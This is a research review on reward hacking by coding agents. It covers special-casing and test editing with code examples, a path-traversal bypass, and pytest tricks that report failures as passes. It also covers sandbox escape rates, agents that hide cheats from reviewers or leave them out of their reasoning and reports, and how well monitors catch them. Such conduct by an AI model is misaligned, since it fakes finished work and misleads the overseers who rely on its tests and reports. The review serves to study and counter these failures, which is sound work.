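Setting a hack's reward to zero works only if someone detects the hack, and it leaves the loophole open. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) tests a different approach in 20 training runs on general software tasks. When an agent exploits a weak check, the system repairs the check so that later attempts gain nothing from the same trick. The reward for the original attempt stays unchanged.

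Repairing the check reduced reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06% over the course of training. The share of held-out tasks that the model could solve in at least one of eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Penalising detected hacks and excluding them from training both worked less well, even with the same detector. Unlike exclusion, repair also keeps difficult tasks in the training set, so the model can still learn from them.

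P2Patch already does something similar when it repairs a single vulnerability, turning every successful bypass into a permanent test. Using that loop as a training reward would take a lot of computation, because each new exploit has to run against many patches. How well it worked would also depend on how good the attacker is.

### Effects outside the task

Reinforcement learning appears to make reward hacking more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related DeepSeek models on the same tasks, and the one with more reinforcement learning exploited the checks much more often. Learning to hack may also lead to misbehaviour beyond the training tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about possible hacks and then trained it in real coding environments that it could exploit.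 It learned the hacks and also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt to sabotage code. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that the hacks were acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, though it still learned to hack. A few months earlier, *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) had reported a similar spread in models that learned from examples of harmless cheating, without reinforcement learning. Both experiments deliberately exposed models to reward hacking, so they show that the effect can occur but not how often an occasional wrong patch in ordinary training would cause it.

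## Special-casing and other cheating observed in coding agents

Developers' finished models can still meet checks that they are able to beat. One of the easiest ways to beat a check is special-casing. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, and one of the tests wrongly says that 7 isn't prime. An agent can pass that test by adding two lines:

```python
def is_prime(n):
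    if n == 7:
        return False
    # correct code for every other number
```

Anyone who calls this function with 7 can see that it is wrong, but the same trick is harder to notice in a security fix. The next function opens a report by name, and a published exploit passes it `../../etc/passwd`, the path to a system file outside the reports folder.

```python
def open_report(name):
    if name == "../../etc/passwd":
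        raise ValueError("bad name")
    return open("/srv/reports/" + name)
```

A replay of the exploit now fails, and ordinary report names still work. But an attacker can still reach the same file by adding `./` to the start of the path, as in `./../../etc/passwd`.

### When a narrow fix is cheating

Blocking a single value is sometimes the right repair. In C, negating a signed integer overflows only for the smallest value the type can hold, so checking for that value fixes the flaw completely. But blocking one file name is not enough, because the flaw is in how the function joins the name to the folder.

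An incomplete block can also be honest. An operator under attack may ask for one to gain a few hours while someone writes a proper fix, or an agent may misunderstand path names and believe it has blocked the only dangerous one. The block is cheating if the agent was asked to repair the flaw, recognised that other names would still work, and presented the block as the repair.

The finished code seldom shows whether the agent cheated. A rule that rejects every name containing `..` is crude, since it also rejects `notes..txt`, but it at least targets the cause. A rule that rejects only the exact exploit string is more suspicious.

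Some researchers count acts of reward hacking without judging the agent's motive. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts an agent as special-casing if it finds the expected results in a file and returns them instead of computing them. It always counts editing a test file as reward hacking, but never just reading one. The total therefore includes some agents that edited a test but also wrote a correct program.

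### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents tests that no correct program can pass, which makes cheating easier to count. A language model altered the tests of two existing benchmarks in one of two ways. A "one-off" change gives one test a wrong expected value, as in the example with 7. A "conflicting" change adds a test that requires a different result for the same input, so an ordinary function can't pass both tests.

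They made both versions of 103 hard LiveCodeBench exercises, each of which asks for a single function, and of 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which involve whole projects. They discarded any altered SWE-bench tests that passed with the developers' fix or with no change to the code.

The agents could read and edit the tests and could usually submit several times. Their instructions said to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. Any pass therefore violated the instructions.

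The eight models were leading models in 2025, so their rates are now dated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off exercises. The table shows how the set-up affected three of the models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
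| Strict instructions and a way to hand the task to a person | 9% | 12% | Much smaller fall |

Instructions mattered even more on the exercises, where stricter wording cut GPT-5's pass rate on conflicting tests from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The loosest wording told the models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so some of the passes under it may have been attempts to obey a contradictory request.

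Besides special-casing and editing tests, some agents created an object that counts as equal to anything. Others counted calls so that the same input could produce different answers. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Making the tests read-only therefore helped most with models like Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

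Passing an altered test doesn't prove that a model meant to deceive. In one Django task, Opus 4.1 had to replace an outdated database setting, but the test had been altered to expect the old setting to take priority. The model followed the test and described this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

They also found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, perhaps because an agent has to understand a project before it can cheat in it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of how newer agents obtain answers instead of working them out, reports the opposite pattern. Agents rarely tried to cheat on easy problems, and more models tried on harder ones. The two results are compatible, because an agent has little reason to cheat on an easy task that it can solve.

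### The same exercises in late 2026

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave the LiveCodeBench exercises to three newer Claude models.

| Model | One-off exercises passed | Conflicting exercises passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

Every pass came from special-casing, and a single special case can't satisfy two conflicting tests. Half of the exercises had conflicting tests, so the overall rates are half the one-off rates.

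Sonnet 5.5's 43% is far above GPT-5's 2.9% on one-off exercises a year earlier, but the set-ups differed. GPT-5 had no tools and up to ten submissions, while Sonnet could run commands and had three submissions.

Ghosh found little sign that agents cheat only after honest attempts have failed. In 16 of the 55 cheats from the main study, which includes some runs with a monitoring notice, the model wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. The number of consecutive failed test runs did not distinguish runs that ended in cheating from those that didn't.

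Sonnet cheated much less when the instructions included one extra sentence. Without it, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 one-off exercises. It cheated on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 when told that a person would review the work, 6 when told "This session is recorded", and 1 when told not to special-case tests. Sonnet solved about as many of the original exercises with the extra sentence as without it.

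The notices could have led Sonnet to hide its cheating rather than cheat less. To test this, Ghosh gave Sonnet a second command line and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 exercises and wrote all four cheats with tools other than the second command line.

Ghosh also asked for a final report after each of the 55 cheats, and every report named the special case. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cheats. Ghosh invited disclosure by asking for anything the user should know, but asking takes almost no effort, and a developer could ask the same about a security patch.

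### Published rates and what they count

Anthropic's published figures mostly concern other kinds of cheating. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, covers reinforcement learning episodes in which the agent looked beyond the material supplied with the task for answers, solutions or hidden tests. A grading model flagged these episodes and judged whether the cheating had earned a reward. In a large group of coding environments, about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes contained rewarded cheating, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

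Attempts were far more common. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent earlier models, the grader flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. The 0.06% figure therefore depends on how well Anthropic had secured the environments as well as on how the model behaved. It also excludes special-casing based on tests that the agent was allowed to see.

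Reward hacking was more common when models operated a computer through its graphical interface. Mythos 5.1 reward hacked in around 15% of new test tasks of this kind, for example by searching for answer files. Anthropic found that about half of its training environments for computer use had rewarded hacking or made it possible, and temporarily removed those environments from later training runs.

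Anthropic also tested whether agents leave their assigned environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which an agent could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

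The company-reported figures most comparable to ImpossibleBench's come from Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the third-party summary *Reward Hacking*, this model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when prompted not to hack. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports an automated review of a Qwen model's work on software tasks. The model tampered with the tests' expected results in 3.7% of runs and with the evaluation software in 8.3%. In 30%, it fitted its code too closely to the visible tests. These behaviours did not seem to help the model in this environment, which the researchers had already hardened. It solved 60% of tasks overall, but between 41% and 52% in runs with one of these behaviours, possibly because they occurred mainly on harder tasks.

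*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a paper by outside researchers, reports an exploit rate of 4.6%, including special-casing, for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 0.9% for GPT-4o and zero for Claude Opus 4.5. All three models are now old.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models copy a hack from another agent's code. They first trained small models that learned to cheat. One of these often submitted a configuration file that makes the testing tool pytest report failures as passes. Other models then saw ten of that model's passing submissions while solving different tasks.

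| Model | Submissions that copied the hack |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

These rates measure how readily a model follows a bad example and don't indicate how often it would cheat without one. They matter for repair systems in which several agents share code.

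### Whether cheating is becoming rarer

Anthropic's own measures mostly show a fall in cheating during 2026, but other evidence is mixed. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, compared models' scores on SWE-bench benchmarks with and without access to known fixes. In one comparison, removing access lowered Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 91% to 82%. Cursor concluded that reward hacking is far more common in newer models than in older ones, although GPT models did not show the same increase. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap between the two scores on one of the benchmarks. These gaps don't directly measure cheating, since stricter conditions may also hinder honest work.

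Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes trials with honeypots, which are tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one honeypot, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

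Even for the same model, results depend heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable or Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an impossible exercise (Ghosh) | 2.8% | 21.7% | – |
| Uses files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox (Anthropic's tests) | 3.3% | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| Cheats in a set of honeypots (peralice) | About 30% | – | About 10% |

Opus 5.5 cheats about ten times as often on the honeypots as on the impossible exercises. That difference is larger than most of the reported improvements from one model to the next. A lower rate on a single measure is still informative if the tasks haven't changed, and recent Claude models have improved on such measures. The evidence doesn't establish that cheating has declined across developers in general.

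*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists what a report should state so that readers can interpret such a rate: what counts as one case, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole.

### How well other models detect cheating

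Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to detect the cheats in their collection. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the single-function exercises but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. The monitoring model accepted the backward-compatibility excuse for the outdated database setting.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced a harder benchmark, TRACE, in January. TRACE contains 517 records of coding sessions, 268 of them with at least one hack. A Claude model wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them. Deshpande and colleagues compared judging each session alone with contrastive detection, in which the judge reads up to ten sessions together and looks for the ones that differ from the rest. A training system that compares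 several attempts at each task could use the same approach.

The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single sessions and 63% on groups. The score, which the paper calls a detection rate, is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked sessions and one for clean ones. Random guessing on the 517 sessions would score about 50%, so the model did no better than chance on single sessions. Hacks were easier to spot in groups with more clean sessions. Models had more trouble with hacks that depend on the code's purpose than with those visible in its form, while people handled both well.

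Ghosh's result looks much better. A Claude judge found all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, and those 5 contained questionable behaviour, such as trying to reach the network. Fixed rules that searched the records for suspicious actions caught only 27 of the cheats. But these cheats were plain special cases in single functions, the judge was from the same model family as the agents, and it could read a record that the agents could not alter.

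That record also showed that in three runs, Sonnet changed the impossible test, ran it, and restored the original in its next step. A reviewer who only compared the files before and after each run would have missed this cheating.

Reading an agent's reasoning can also miss hacks. Hu and colleagues found that the written reasoning of two of their four trained models almost always omitted or disguised the hack. The researchers confirmed a hack only if the code contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests, and failed a stricter run that bypassed pytest. Having an agent review the code before submission reduced hacks, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

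An agent's report can be misleading too. peralice first thought several of the grader's cheating flags on Fable 5.2 were false alarms because the model's explanations sounded honest, but the numbers reported in them turned out to differ from those in its code.

### What carries over to security fixes

The impossible tasks come from general programming, so their cheating rates are weak evidence of how often an agent will special-case an exploit. The cheating methods transfer more easily to security work. An agent that can read the proof of concept can copy its input into a condition, and one that can edit the tests can weaken them. Defenders can also borrow the countermeasures by explicitly forbidding special-casing, letting the agent report that it has no fix, keeping the tests and records out of its reach, and asking at the end what the patch leaves unfixed.

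Cheating is harder to measure in security work than in ImpossibleBench, where any pass is evidence of cheating because no correct program can pass. When an agent patches a vulnerability, a correct fix and a special case both stop the recorded exploit. The difference shows only when someone attacks by another route, and a patch that doesn't stop that attack could just as well be an honest mistake. A model judging the patch would also need to know which other inputs reach the flaw, and the off-by-one errors that 1Password's graders missed suggest that such judgments can be unreliable.

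There is little direct evidence of cheating in security tasks. Wang and colleagues found three special-cased patches from Codex, but they examined the code, not the model's motives, and fuzzing had already removed some of the weakest patches. The superficial patches that Meta saw after retries don't show the model's motives either. 1Password excluded 400 attempts, about 6% of its total, but these were apparently searches for the official patch rather than special-casing.
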